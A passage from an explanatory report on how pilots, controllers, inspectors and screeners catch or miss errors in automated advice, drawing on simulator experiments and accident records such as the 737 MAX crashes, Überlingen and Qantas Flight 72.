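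Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer offer the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare them. They also suggest a warning when a route passes near developing weather. They did not test either idea, and they point out that pilots might still focus on the routes offered and miss a better one. But the first idea does point to a weakness in ordinary ranked lists, whose top three routes could all pass through the same gap and leave the pilot without a real choice.

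### The same experiment with dispatchers

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, another NASA report, describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who might be expected to resist a bad suggestion better than pilots do because they plan routes every working day. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) drew conclusions from the dispatchers and the 30 pilots together in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*.

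Smith and colleagues call software brittle when it works well in the situations its designers foresaw and badly in others. Brittleness can come from an oversight, a programming mistake, or a deliberate decision to keep the software's model of the task simple. The usual "safety valve" is a person in the loop, but they found that this can fail when the advice arrives early. A suggestion shown while people are still working out the problem affects how they see the situation and judge the alternatives, and a poor one can push them strongly towards a poor decision. A captain and a dispatcher who both see it at the start may each explore several routes and still choose the same bad one.

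### The closed airport at Hamburg

Thirty years after the San Antonio flight, Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question about diversions. The 32 pilots in their study flew a simulated Airbus A320 with the diversion tool on a tablet next to them. Eight pilots used each of four versions:

- The basic version showed nearby airports on a map and in a table, with runways, weather, fuel and flying time. It gave no advice.
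- The recommendation version ranked the airports after an emergency began and marked up to three of them.
- The continuous-support version showed the table throughout the flight and coloured possible problems yellow or red. It never recommended an airport.
- The combined version gave these hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

Every pilot faced the same three problems in the same order. In the first, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva. The tool recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a good choice meant to establish some trust. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and the European mainland, and the tool recommended Casablanca.

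The researchers expected pilots to resist choosing Casablanca, because four pilots in an earlier discussion group had said they would rather land in Faro or return to Tenerife. In the simulator, 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had no advice. Fourteen mentioned a general preference for Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer and the passenger was very ill. Pilots chose differently under time pressure than the discussion group had, which is a good reason not to rely on interviews to predict how people would treat a recommendation.

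The 16 pilots who saw recommendations followed the top one on both problems, but nearly all the pilots who saw none chose the same airports. The 32 acceptances are therefore weak evidence that the pilots relied heavily on the advice, and an airline that tracked only how often its crews accepted advice would learn very little from them.

The third problem contained the planted error. About an hour before landing in Hamburg, pilots learned that a power cut had closed the airport for several hours. The tool ranked Hanover first because it is the usual alternative and has good ground connections to Hamburg. But the tool did not account for traffic, and every other flight bound for Hamburg also needed somewhere to land. In the real event behind this scenario, Hanover had filled up.

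Pilots in the discussion group had brought up traffic without prompting, so it was fair to expect professionals to consider it. The researchers also told the 32 pilots to think beyond the tool, as they would on a real flight, and warned them that it ignored anything not shown in the table. If a pilot asked about traffic or planned to check it, the experimenter replied that Hanover was running out of space. Choosing Hanover therefore meant the pilot had not considered traffic.

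| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic | Avoided Hanover for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Six of the eight pilots with recommendations made the mistake, compared with one of the eight without any AI. If recommendations had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 2% of the time (one-sided p = 0.02). The risk was six times as high with recommendations, but the 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.92 to 39, which just includes 1, or no increase. The two calculations disagree slightly because the interval uses an approximation that works poorly with groups of eight.

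If one of the six had gone elsewhere, the p-value would have risen to about 0.06. Zhang and colleagues also compared three AI versions with the basic one, and a strict correction for running three tests would require a p-value below 0.017. The result is suggestive and in the same direction as the earlier study's, but it is far from a reliable estimate, since on these numbers the true share of such pilots who would go to Hanover could be anything from about 41% to 93%.

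The difference looks smaller in the last two columns of the table. Two pilots with the basic version avoided Hanover only because Berlin was closer, and they didn't report noticing the problem. Five pilots with the basic version rejected Hanover because of traffic, compared with two with the recommendation version, and a gap of that size could easily be chance. Some of the harm from a recommendation may therefore come from drawing people to an airport they would otherwise have passed over for unrelated reasons.

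Regulators should probably worry most that six of the eight pilots with recommendations didn't think of traffic, even though they had been told that the tool ignored anything outside the table. EASA's guidance and the AI Act ask for this sort of disclosure. But a general warning that the list is incomplete doesn't name the missing factors, so pilots still have to think of them on their own.

### What continuous support changed

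Of the eight pilots with recommendations, three ignored the tool's suggestions at first and thought of their own options. The two pilots who considered the traffic were both in this group. All five who began with the recommended airports chose Hanover. This fits the argument against reasoning backward from an answer, though the three pilots chose this approach themselves and may have been more careful to begin with.

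In the medical emergency, pilots with continuous support seem to have thought more independently. Several who had seen the hints while flying over the sea already had Casablanca in mind for anything urgent. Six of the eight pilots with the combined version used the recommendation to confirm their own idea, compared with two of the eight who had recommendations alone.

The preparation was less useful at Hamburg, because a backup plan only helps if the problem resembles the one the pilot imagined. Pilots had mostly prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing, but the closure left them plenty of time to decide where to take the passengers. In the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes handling the engine while the aircraft flew on, so part of their earlier assessment of the situation was out of date.

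The hints also caused trouble. Berlin and some other airports had slightly wet runways, and the tool coloured this red. Pilots with the basic version saw the same runway reports and dismissed them briefly or didn't mention them. With the hints, many pilots agreed that the runways were fine but still found the colour hard to ignore. One said, "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good", and explained that this was why he had looked at Hanover. Half of the pilots with continuous support chose Hanover, although the tool had never recommended it.

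A coloured cell is advice as well as information, because someone decided when it should turn red. EASA's scheme would place these coloured hints at a lower level than the ranked recommendations, but this experiment suggests that lower-level support can still steer people to a poor choice.

Three pilots chose Hanover with the combined version, the best result of the three versions with AI. Zhang and colleagues conclude that continuous support lets designers include recommendations with less overreliance. That may be true, but they tested each version only against the basic one. Comparing the six pilots who chose Hanover with recommendations alone to the three who did with the combined version gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.16, so the improvement could be due to chance.

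### The time it took to decide

In the engine failure, the AI version with recommendations saved an average of 85 seconds over the basic version, the one with continuous support saved 99, and the one with both saved 119. Only the last two savings were significant at the 5% level. Saving even 85 seconds would help a captain who has five minutes to choose an airport.

In the medical emergency, recommendations alone did not clearly save time compared with the basic version. Most pilots checked the nearest airport, which they could do quickly from a plain table. The combined version was 82 seconds faster than recommendations alone, though this difference is uncertain (p = 0.07). It was probably faster because pilots who already had a plan could take the recommendation as confirmation, while those without one had to stop and check it.

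At Hamburg, the pilots were not in a hurry and took about equally long with each version. Those given recommendations looked over the options and still accepted an airport that was filling up. More time alone would probably not have helped the pilots who missed the traffic problem.

Timing started when the pilot opened the tool or switched it to emergency mode, so it left out the time that pilots with continuous support had spent looking at the table earlier in the flight. Pilots can easily spare that attention on a quiet cruise, but on a busy flight it would compete with other work. Nine pilots said that the hints helped them get to know the system and stay aware of their surroundings.

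Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or suggested adding them, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. One who had used the combined version feared the reaction "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover". All the pilots accepted the hints, which they found less patronising than recommendations. Acceptance is a poor guide to safety, though, because pilots with the hints could also go wrong without feeling that they had been told what to do.

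### From a simulator to a real flight

Each of the two planning experiments contained one deliberately difficult error. In the Hamburg scenario, the recommendation looked sensible and the other airports had slightly worse weather. Pilots would presumably have caught a recommendation to land at an airport they didn't have enough fuel to reach. The 75% who went to Hanover were responding to a plausible omission, so an airline can't use that figure as the general rate at which crews miss errors.

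Planting errors also makes them far more common than they would probably be in real use. In these studies, one in every three or four suggestions was poor, and pilots had used the tool for a couple of hours at most. A real tool might be right for years. The monitoring experiment of 1993 suggests that people check less when automation behaves consistently, so the simulator could make pilots look more watchful than they would be after a year of good recommendations. Knowing that researchers were observing them may also have made them more careful. On the other hand, a bad choice in the simulator could not hurt anyone, and a pilot with 180 passengers on board might check more carefully.

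Each pilot also worked alone, with nobody to disagree. Zhang and colleagues used single pilots partly because finding pairs who were free at the same time would have shrunk the sample or made the study impossible. On a real flight, a first officer might have asked how many other aircraft were going to Hanover. If each pilot had a 25% chance of noticing the error, as in the recommendation group, and the two thought independently, at least one would notice 44% of the time. They would still miss more than half of these errors, and two pilots reading the same tablet are unlikely to be that independent.

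Only two of the 32 pilots were captains, so most would have been that first officer. Their median age was 31, and the median pilot had flown between one and two real diversions. Older captains might have remembered a day when an airport filled up, but Layton and colleagues found no apparent link between experience and performance among their more experienced pilots. With ten people in each group, they could have missed one.

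Air traffic control would probably have caught the Hanover mistake as well. A crew asking to divert there would have learned that the airport was nearly full and could have gone to Berlin instead. This would have used some fuel and several minutes, which matters little an hour from landing but a great deal if the crew has only enough fuel for one attempt. The experiment included no similar check for the gap between the two storms on the way to San Antonio. A real crew would have had its own weather radar and perhaps a dispatcher watching the same storms, but the aircraft would already have been heading east by the time either could have caught the mistake.

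## Experiments with controllers, mechanics and security screeners

Researchers have tested pilots with wrong advice far more often than they have tested most people who work on the ground. They have repeated the route-planning experiment with dispatchers and run several experiments with air traffic controllers and airport baggage screeners. There seems to be no published detection rate for other jobs, including those of the operations controllers who rebuild an airline's schedule after a storm, the traffic planners who receive recommendations from tools like SMART, and the mechanics who might ask a language model what to repair.

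### When a conflict detector misses a conflict

Controllers look for conflicts, pairs of aircraft whose paths will bring them too close together. Software can look for them too, but then the controller may stop looking. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested this with experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots would make more of their own routing decisions.

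When the software was reliable, the controllers performed better and had less work. In a second experiment the software was inaccurate, and controllers detected one conflict better without it than with it. Like the Hamburg scenario, a result about one conflict can't give a general detection rate. But the controllers were doing a version of their own job, so inexperience doesn't explain what they missed.

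An older experiment for the FAA found much less harm. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989), 40 students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. Half the students had software that alerted them to these pairs. It caught 22 of the 24 pairs, missing one in the first half-hour and one near the end. The researchers had warned the students that it would miss a few.

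| Pair that the software missed | Students with the software | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 20 of 20 noticed, after 28.2 seconds on average | 20 of 20 noticed, after 14.1 seconds |
| Near the end | 15 of 20 noticed, after 26.0 seconds | 16 of 20 noticed, after 23.9 seconds |

Overall, students with the software caught 87.5% of its misses, and students without it caught 90% of the same pairs. The software slowed students down at first. Two airliners flying towards each other at 450 knots get about 3.5 nautical miles closer in 14 seconds, and controllers normally have to keep aircraft at the same altitude five miles apart on this kind of route. The delay is harmless if the conflict is ten minutes away but serious if it is one minute away. It is also an average, and a few students took far longer than the rest to spot the first miss.

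By the end, the students' self-rated boredom had roughly doubled, and both groups were slow. Two hours at the screen seem to have hurt their performance more than the software did.

The students only had to watch, whereas real controllers also talk to pilots and hand flights over to colleagues. In the 1993 monitoring experiment, people likewise caught the automation's failures easily when they had no other task. So the FAA result probably shows what people can do under good conditions, and Metzger and Parasuraman's result is a better guide to a busy control room.

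Software that also proposes a solution can fail in another way, by proposing a turn that avoids one conflict but leads the aircraft into a second. In a simulation with 24 participants that included this kind of failure, the software still improved performance and reduced workload compared with manual control. Imperfect advice can be worth having if people would make more mistakes without it.

### European trials of AI advice

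Recent European trials have mostly tested whether controllers accept and understand AI advice. The largest covered here was part of the MAHALO project. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports simulations with 34 Italian and Swedish controllers, 32 of whom provided usable data.

Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. The researchers used these solutions to produce two kinds of advice, one in the controller's own style and one in the style of the whole group. A third kind came from an algorithm that ignored their preferences. Some weeks later, the controllers worked through two of the conflicts nine times each, with all three kinds of advice and three amounts of explanation. The simplest display showed only a line for the new heading. The next added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds,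 and the fullest also gave a written explanation, including how far apart the aircraft would pass.

More explanation had no significant overall effect, though controllers tended to view the advice less favourably when it was explained more fully. The effect seems to have depended on how much distance each controller liked to leave between aircraft, as some disagreed with the algorithm once they could see what it was aiming for. In one scenario with the fullest explanation, controllers whose usual margin was close to the algorithm's typically left the distance as it was, while those who preferred a different margin typically changed it by about 2.6 nautical miles.

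Westin and colleagues conclude that explanations should help users judge whether advice suits the situation, and that better understanding won't necessarily bring more acceptance. This standard is sensible, and some rejections would count as successes under it. It also makes false overrides harder to count, because a controller can change the machine's advice, for example by adding five degrees to a safe turn, without making a mistake.

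The evidence on personal advice is less consistent. In one Swedish scenario, controllers agreed more with advice in their own style than with the algorithm's, but in one Italian scenario, the Italian controllers preferred the algorithm's. The personal models were based on only six attempts at each conflict, and most controllers hadn't solved the same conflict the same way every time. Westin and colleagues still see personalisation as a way to make advice more acceptable. But it could also make errors harder to catch, because advice modelled on a controller's habits will tend to repeat that controller's oversights and will look right to the person who is supposed to notice them. The trial can't show how often this would happen because the researchers planted no unsafe advice.

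In another trial, described in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues showed 21 experienced and student controllers an algorithm's solutions to conflicts between aircraft. The plain version showed the new paths and listed the instructions to give. A second version added a heat map of the safe and dangerous paths that the algorithm had explored. A third showed the solution as a series of pictures, including an alternative and the latest moment to act.

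Participants rated how well they understood why the algorithm had proposed its solution. On easy conflicts the three versions scored 4.33, 4.33 and 4.22 out of 5, and on hard conflicts all three scored 3.44. So the explanations didn't raise the ratings on hard conflicts, where controllers would need them most. The ratings also measure only how well participants felt they understood, and people can feel they understand a wrong answer. The plain version also did best when participants rated whether they would like to use the tool in future.

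*Ecological interface design* (Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2017) included faulty advice, so it came closer to testing whether people catch the automation's errors. Sixteen participants monitored automation that solved conflicts, and had to step in when its advice was faulty. They used a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, like the one in MAHALO. Making the links between the parts of this display explicit helped participants detect and diagnose faults in complex traffic, but it also made them more inclined to take control whether or not anything was wrong. In signal detection terms, the display may have both improved their sensitivity to faults and lowered their threshold for rejecting the automation's advice.

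Some planned tools would give controllers less to approve. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes a prototype assistant for remote control towers that can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them, which is level 6 on the ten-point scale. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) uses a regulated assessment framework to test how well AI agents can do the controller's job. An agent that scores well can be expected to make fewer errors, but a controller working beside it could still miss the ones that remain.

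### Damaged engine blades

Maintenance staff inspect engine blades mainly by pushing a small camera called a borescope into the assembled engine, or by taking the blades out and examining them one by one. Researchers showed 137 blade images to 50 people from the industry, collecting 6,850 judgements, and found that accuracy was significantly lower for the borescope images. An inspector with only a poor image will also find it harder to correct software that judges the same image.

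Researchers built an image-processing program for small sets of blade images. It missed 17% of the damaged blades and raised a false alarm on 46% of the sound ones. If an inspector used it on 1,000 blades, 100 of them damaged, it would flag 83 of the damaged blades and 414 of the sound ones, so only about one flag in six would be right. The inspector would have to dismiss hundreds of false alarms without dismissing the real ones, and then find the 17 damaged blades among the 503 that the program had passed. Better software would reduce both tasks, but it would also make it easier for the inspector to neglect checking the blades it had passed.

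When researchers compared people with inspection software on images, the people did better. A 3D scanner did better than people on blades they could hold, though it took much longer. These studies compared people with machines, but an airline needs to know what an inspector does after seeing the machine's results. An inspector who is better than the software could still do worse with its help by looking only where it has drawn a box. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by showing inspectors the same images again with the software's marks on them, including the wrong ones.

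The same goes for language-model assistants in the hangar. A useful experiment would ask technicians to complete repairs with an assistant that sometimes gave the wrong part number or left out a step, and record who checked the maintenance manual, where they could reliably catch the error. It should mainly measure whether technicians still open the manual on a night shift, after the assistant has given 50 correct answers.

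### Screeners who ignore true alarms

Baggage scanners can detect possible explosives and mark them on the X-ray image. A screener then decides whether the alarm is correct. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) tested 122 airport screeners on a simulated version of this task and varied how reliable the alarms were.

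Whether screeners acted on an alarm depended on the alarms' positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true. With a 20% false-alarm rate, only three alarms in ten were true, and screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets, a form of underreliance also called the cry-wolf effect. If the scanner marked 90 out of 100 well-hidden bombs, screeners would act on only about 45 of those alarms.

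The screeners had reason to be sceptical because most alarms were false. They would have even more reason at a real airport, where bombs are so rare that almost every alarm is false. Hügli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond when fewer than half of the alarms are true. They also warn against describing a scanner by its accuracy alone, because two systems with the same accuracy can produce very different proportions of false alarms.

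Another solution is to take the decision away from the screener and send every bag that triggers an alarm straight to a separate search. In experiments with screeners at two international airports, this detected more threats than letting them clear alarms on the screen, but it also produced slightly more false alarms. It works because searching a harmless bag does little damage. Pilots can't divert after every alarm, because that would create other dangers.

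The alarms also helped newer screeners more than experienced ones. Experienced screeners detected homemade bombs well without help, and the alarms improved only their detection of bare explosives. Screeners with about a year in the job improved substantially at detecting both. An airport that tested the system only on its newest staff would overestimate how much it helps more experienced staff.

An explosives detector doesn't look for guns or knives, so a screener who relies on it can miss them. In another experiment, screeners missed more knives when the system raised a false explosives alarm elsewhere in the image than when it raised no alarm. Counting false alarms and missed threats separately could hide this effect. Similarly, a dispatcher busy checking a doubtful storm warning could overlook a closed runway.

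Telling people why the automation fails may not solve this. In one baggage-screening experiment, participants given an explanation took longer to respond but detected no more.

### Lists of military targets

A 2007 military study by Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman, *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task*, tested ranked lists more directly. Eighteen participants decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. One form of support only organised the relevant information. Three others recommended what to do, ranging from a prioritised list of options to a single choice. The support was right either 80% or 60% of the time.

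Reliable support of every kind made decisions faster. When the more reliable version gave wrong advice, all three forms of recommendation reduced accuracy more than the information display did. With the less reliable version, wrong information also did harm. Participants who received a list could see other options, but wrong recommendations still reduced their accuracy. Rovira and colleagues advise designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations to provide information instead, or tools for inspecting the raw data.

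The experiment had only eighteen participants, and its advice was wrong one time in five, an error rate no airline would accept. The comparison is still useful because it separates the effect of showing facts from the effect of proposing an answer, which the blade and baggage experiments don't do. Its result also agrees with those from Hamburg, where pilots without recommendations made the traffic mistake least often.

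The US Air Force has since tested AI that proposes courses of action to its battle managers. Its published results from the 2025 trials mostly cover how quickly the software and people produced plans, and how many of those plans were workable. To learn whether officers could oversee the software, the Air Force would also have to count how many unworkable plans the officers approved.

### Time, evidence and feedback

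The jobs differ in ways that affect how far a result from one of them applies to another.

| Job | Time for a decision | Evidence the person can check | How a missed error comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controller | Seconds to minutes | Live radar, flight plans and radio calls | Often within minutes, as aircraft get closer |
| Baggage screener | Seconds | The X-ray image, or the bag itself if someone opens it | Rarely, apart from planted test images |
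| Engine inspector or mechanic | Minutes to hours | The part, test readings and the manual, but sometimes only a camera image | After weeks or months, or never |
| Military planner | Seconds to hours | Reports and sensor data, which may be old | Late, and often without a clear cause |

Controllers probably have the best conditions for learning when to distrust a tool. *Trustworthy AI* (2025) found that UK controllers work safely with tools that aren't completely dependable. Controllers learn from daily use where each tool goes wrong, and they share this knowledge and their workarounds with colleagues on the same watch. They can therefore ignore a tool where it usually fails and rely on it elsewhere, so they catch more of its errors without often overriding it when it's right.

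This kind of learning needs errors that follow a pattern and happen often enough to notice. It would work well for a tool that always misjudges climbing aircraft, but less well for a trained model that fails once a year in an unfamiliar situation or whose weaknesses change with every update. Most of the alerts real controllers get are also unnecessary, so experience can teach them when to use a tool, but also to ignore it.

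More time helps only if people learn whether they were right. Suppose the software tells the mechanic in the invented diversion to replace a hydraulic pump when a faulty valve caused the loss of pressure. The mechanic has all night and a test bench to check the advice. But if the fault comes back a week later at another airport, a different mechanic will find the valve, and the first may go on trusting the software.

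## Records from real operations: accidents, warnings and acceptance rates

Operational records can show what real crews did under real pressure, which a simulator can't, but they seldom contain enough to calculate how often crews catch the software's errors. For example, if software wrongly blames a pump for a fault in a valve and a mechanic follows its advice, the airline's records will show a new pump and, a week later, a new valve. They won't show that software recommended the pump, or that a mechanic at another airport rejected similar advice that night.

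The calculation must include the errors people caught as well as the ones they missed. Investigators closely examine misses that end in a crash, but when a captain notices the blocked runway and lands normally at another airport, usually nobody records it. Accident reports alone would therefore make people look much worse at checking machines than they are.

Voluntary incident reports fill part of this gap. In the United States, pilots, controllers, mechanics and dispatchers can send confidential reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and some of these reports describe errors that someone caught in time. Because people choose what to report, the number of reports doesn't show how often errors occur or are caught. A dispatcher who never noticed that a suggested route was poor can't report it. A useful report about an AI tool would have to include what the tool recommended, what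 the person could see at the time, and how the error was discovered.

### The 737 MAX and the pilots Boeing assumed

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. In the version Boeing first delivered, MCAS could activate when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and either of two sensors gave a high reading for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the pilot trimmed the nose back up and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

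On October 29, 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, but only partly countered the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people. Less than five months later, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed and killed 157.

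According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would re-trim immediately and follow the procedure they had memorised. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them to class the failure as "major", the second-lowest of four severity levels. That rating determined how strict the system's safety requirements had to be, so Boeing had in effect designed the system around a detection rate close to 100%.

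Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but it moved the stabilizer without simulating the faulty sensor that would cause the movement. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls get heavier and saw the nose drop. The Lion Air and Ethiopian crews also had a control column that shook to warn of a stall, and alerts that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. One bad sensor caused all of this, and nothing in the cockpit showed the pilots which problem to deal with first.

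A different crew coped with the same sensor fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several pushes, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose down. The captain turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return, and turned it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a pressure warning light. The NTSB's summary of his report does not include the nose-down movements. Investigators could reconstruct how the crew had handled those movements because the flight recorder still held the data when the aircraft crashed on its next flight. If that next flight had landed safely, the earlier crew's catch might never have appeared in an official report.

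Pilots could also catch the fault and still crash. After the first crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the fault and told pilots to use the cutout switches to keep the electric trim off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew discussed those switches, and the recorded data are consistent with their having used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. The data suggest that the electric trim was on again about half a minute before impact, and that MCAS pushed the nose down again.

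The three flights can't be used to estimate a detection rate. Investigators looked at them because two ended in disaster, and the NTSB said its report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions. The report does show that pilots responded in three different ways to much the same failure, and that none of these responses matched Boeing's assumptions. The board recommended that the FAA develop "robust tools and methods" for checking such assumptions and then write them into its rules. In 2002, a joint FAA-industry study had already found that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

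### Überlingen

MCAS acted without human approval. Before the collision near Überlingen, in southern Germany, on July 1, 2002, pilots had seconds to choose between two contradictory pieces of advice.

A Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were at the same altitude on crossing paths. Both carried TCAS, the standard collision-avoidance system, which first warns the crew of nearby traffic and then, if necessary, tells them to climb or descend. When both aircraft have it, the units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. A center in Zurich was controlling both aircraft, with one controller working while another rested. The German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) gives the sequence of events to the second.

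| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins an instruction to descend quickly | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS says to climb, just as the crew starts to descend | TCAS says to descend, and the crew does so about two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledges it | |
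| 21:35:19 | | The crew tells the controller about its TCAS descent |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS says to climb faster | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision | Collision |

All 71 people died. A copilot with no official duties on the Tupolev's flight noticed that TCAS and the controller had given contradictory instructions. Three seconds after the TCAS instruction, the copilot pointed out that it was to climb. The instructor, who was in command, replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The copilot asked, "Descend?" The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the control column, but then the controller repeated the instruction to descend, and the descent continued. Eight seconds before the collision, the copilot again said that the TCAS instruction was to climb.

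The crew relied too little on a machine that was right, but noticing that two sources of advice disagree doesn't show which one is wrong. They could not know that the other aircraft had a TCAS instruction to descend, and neither could the controller until that aircraft's crew reported it, 13 seconds before the collision. A captain whose tablet recommends one airport while the dispatcher recommends another would have a similar problem, but would have minutes to ask why.

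The BFU listed the late instruction and the Tupolev's continued descent as immediate causes. It also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory TCAS rules, and an air navigation company that had tolerated single-controller night shifts for years. In a passage that FlightGlobal quotes, the bureau explained that the system's design allows no response to an instruction except following it. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) gave TCAS instructions precedence over a controller's, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*.

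Regulators therefore resolved the conflict by taking most of the decision away from the pilot, even though the captain keeps final legal authority. This makes sense for a system that solves one narrow problem using data from both aircraft and works only if both crews obey. The same rule would be a poor one for a ranked list of airports, because the captain may well have information the software lacks.

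### Qantas Flight 72

Crews sometimes recover well from a computer's mistake. On October 7, 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending false readings. Two minutes later, the flight control computers reacted to false angle-of-attack readings by pitching the aircraft down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

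Less than three minutes later, the computers caused a second, less severe drop. The crew judged that more could follow, so they diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia, declared an emergency and landed about 50 minutes after the first drop. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau called their response "timely and appropriate" in its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

The pilots did not catch the error before it did harm. They had two minutes of warnings, most of them false, and the faulty unit was passing its air data to other systems as valid. They limited the consequences well, and the circumstances helped. Their aircraft lost 650 feet in the first drop, from 37,000 feet, whereas the Lion Air crew faced repeated nose-down pushes soon after takeoff. The ATSB thought it very unlikely that this software flaw could have caused anything worse.

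The computers compared readings from three units, and if one of the first two strayed from the others, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked unless the false readings came in spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests had all missed this flaw. It affected an aircraft's flight path only once in more than 28 million flight hours, so no pilot could have learned from experience to expect it.

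### What carries over to learned models

MCAS, TCAS and the A330's computers followed hand-written rules rather than learned models. Airbus could therefore find and rewrite the rule that had failed, and the ATSB could say the same type of accident would not happen again. A developer who retrains a model after an error can rarely promise that. These accidents also provide no estimate of how often a learned model will be wrong, or how easily a person will recognise the kind of mistake it makes.

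The problem of bad input data does carry over to trained models. On the 737 MAX and the A330, software acted on false readings, as the tablet did in the invented diversion. A trained model given the same readings could be equally wrong.

The weakness in Boeing's simulator tests is also relevant to the experiments with planted errors. The pilots in the Hamburg scenario, for example, had an aircraft with no faults. With a hydraulic failure, several alarms and a controller on the radio, they might have caught even fewer errors. Companies that test a diversion tool with one wrong recommendation and nothing else going on could repeat Boeing's mistake.

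### How often pilots follow TCAS

Accidents are too few and too unusual to show how people normally respond to a machine. For TCAS, radar records can show this because the aircraft's transponder sends each instruction to the ground. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of these records from the busiest European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. It examined 1,176 initial instructions that lasted at least eight seconds.

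They measured compliance in two ways. The strict method checks whether the aircraft has reached the required rate of climb or descent after a set time. The second method allows the pilot five seconds to react and limits how sharply the aircraft has to change direction. Under the second method's assumptions, an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute needs about 11 seconds to follow an instruction to climb at the same rate, so a pilot who responds correctly will fail the strict test at eight seconds.

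| Result | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed, strict method | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Followed, second method | 55.0% | 53.7% |
| Weakly followed, second method | 31.4% | 28.4% |

In the weak responses, pilots moved the aircraft the right way, but too slowly or too late. Weak and full responses together make up about 86% at eight seconds. In the rest, pilots did too much, did nothing or went the wrong way. Under the strict method, 34% of responses were wrong-way after eight seconds, but Michalski and Drozdowski think this method may count too many of them. Settling this would require data from the aircraft themselves.

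For instructions to climb or descend, full compliance never exceeded 33% with either method. Compliance was higher for instructions to level off, which made up 65% of the total. TCAS typically issues these when an aircraft is approaching its assigned altitude fast and another is flying just above or below it. The pilot may already be planning to level off and see no danger, which could be one reason for a slow response, but the study did not cover the reasons.

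Compliance with climb and descend instructions was poor at high altitude as well as low. The records therefore don't support the idea that pilots fail to comply mainly because they can see the other aircraft at low altitude and decide for themselves, which is another common explanation. Lack of training may be part of the problem. *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, reports that about 5% of pilots involved in cases of non-compliance had received no TCAS training in the previous five years.

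These figures suggest that people don't simply obey machines. In the 1998 simulator study, every pilot who received the false fire message shut down the engine, but real pilots often fail to carry out a collision-avoidance instruction fully, even though the rules require them to. The two findings are compatible because a pilot who believes TCAS may still fly the manoeuvre too gently. The radar data don't show whether a pilot doubted the instruction or was just slow to carry it out.

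The figures measure what pilots did with TCAS instructions. Nobody sorted those instructions into right and wrong ones, so the figures are not detection rates either. The system is worth having despite imperfect compliance. In *TCAS RA not followed*, Blajev and Drozdowski give an estimate that it cuts the risk of a mid-air collision to about a fifth, and they add that better compliance would reduce the risk further.

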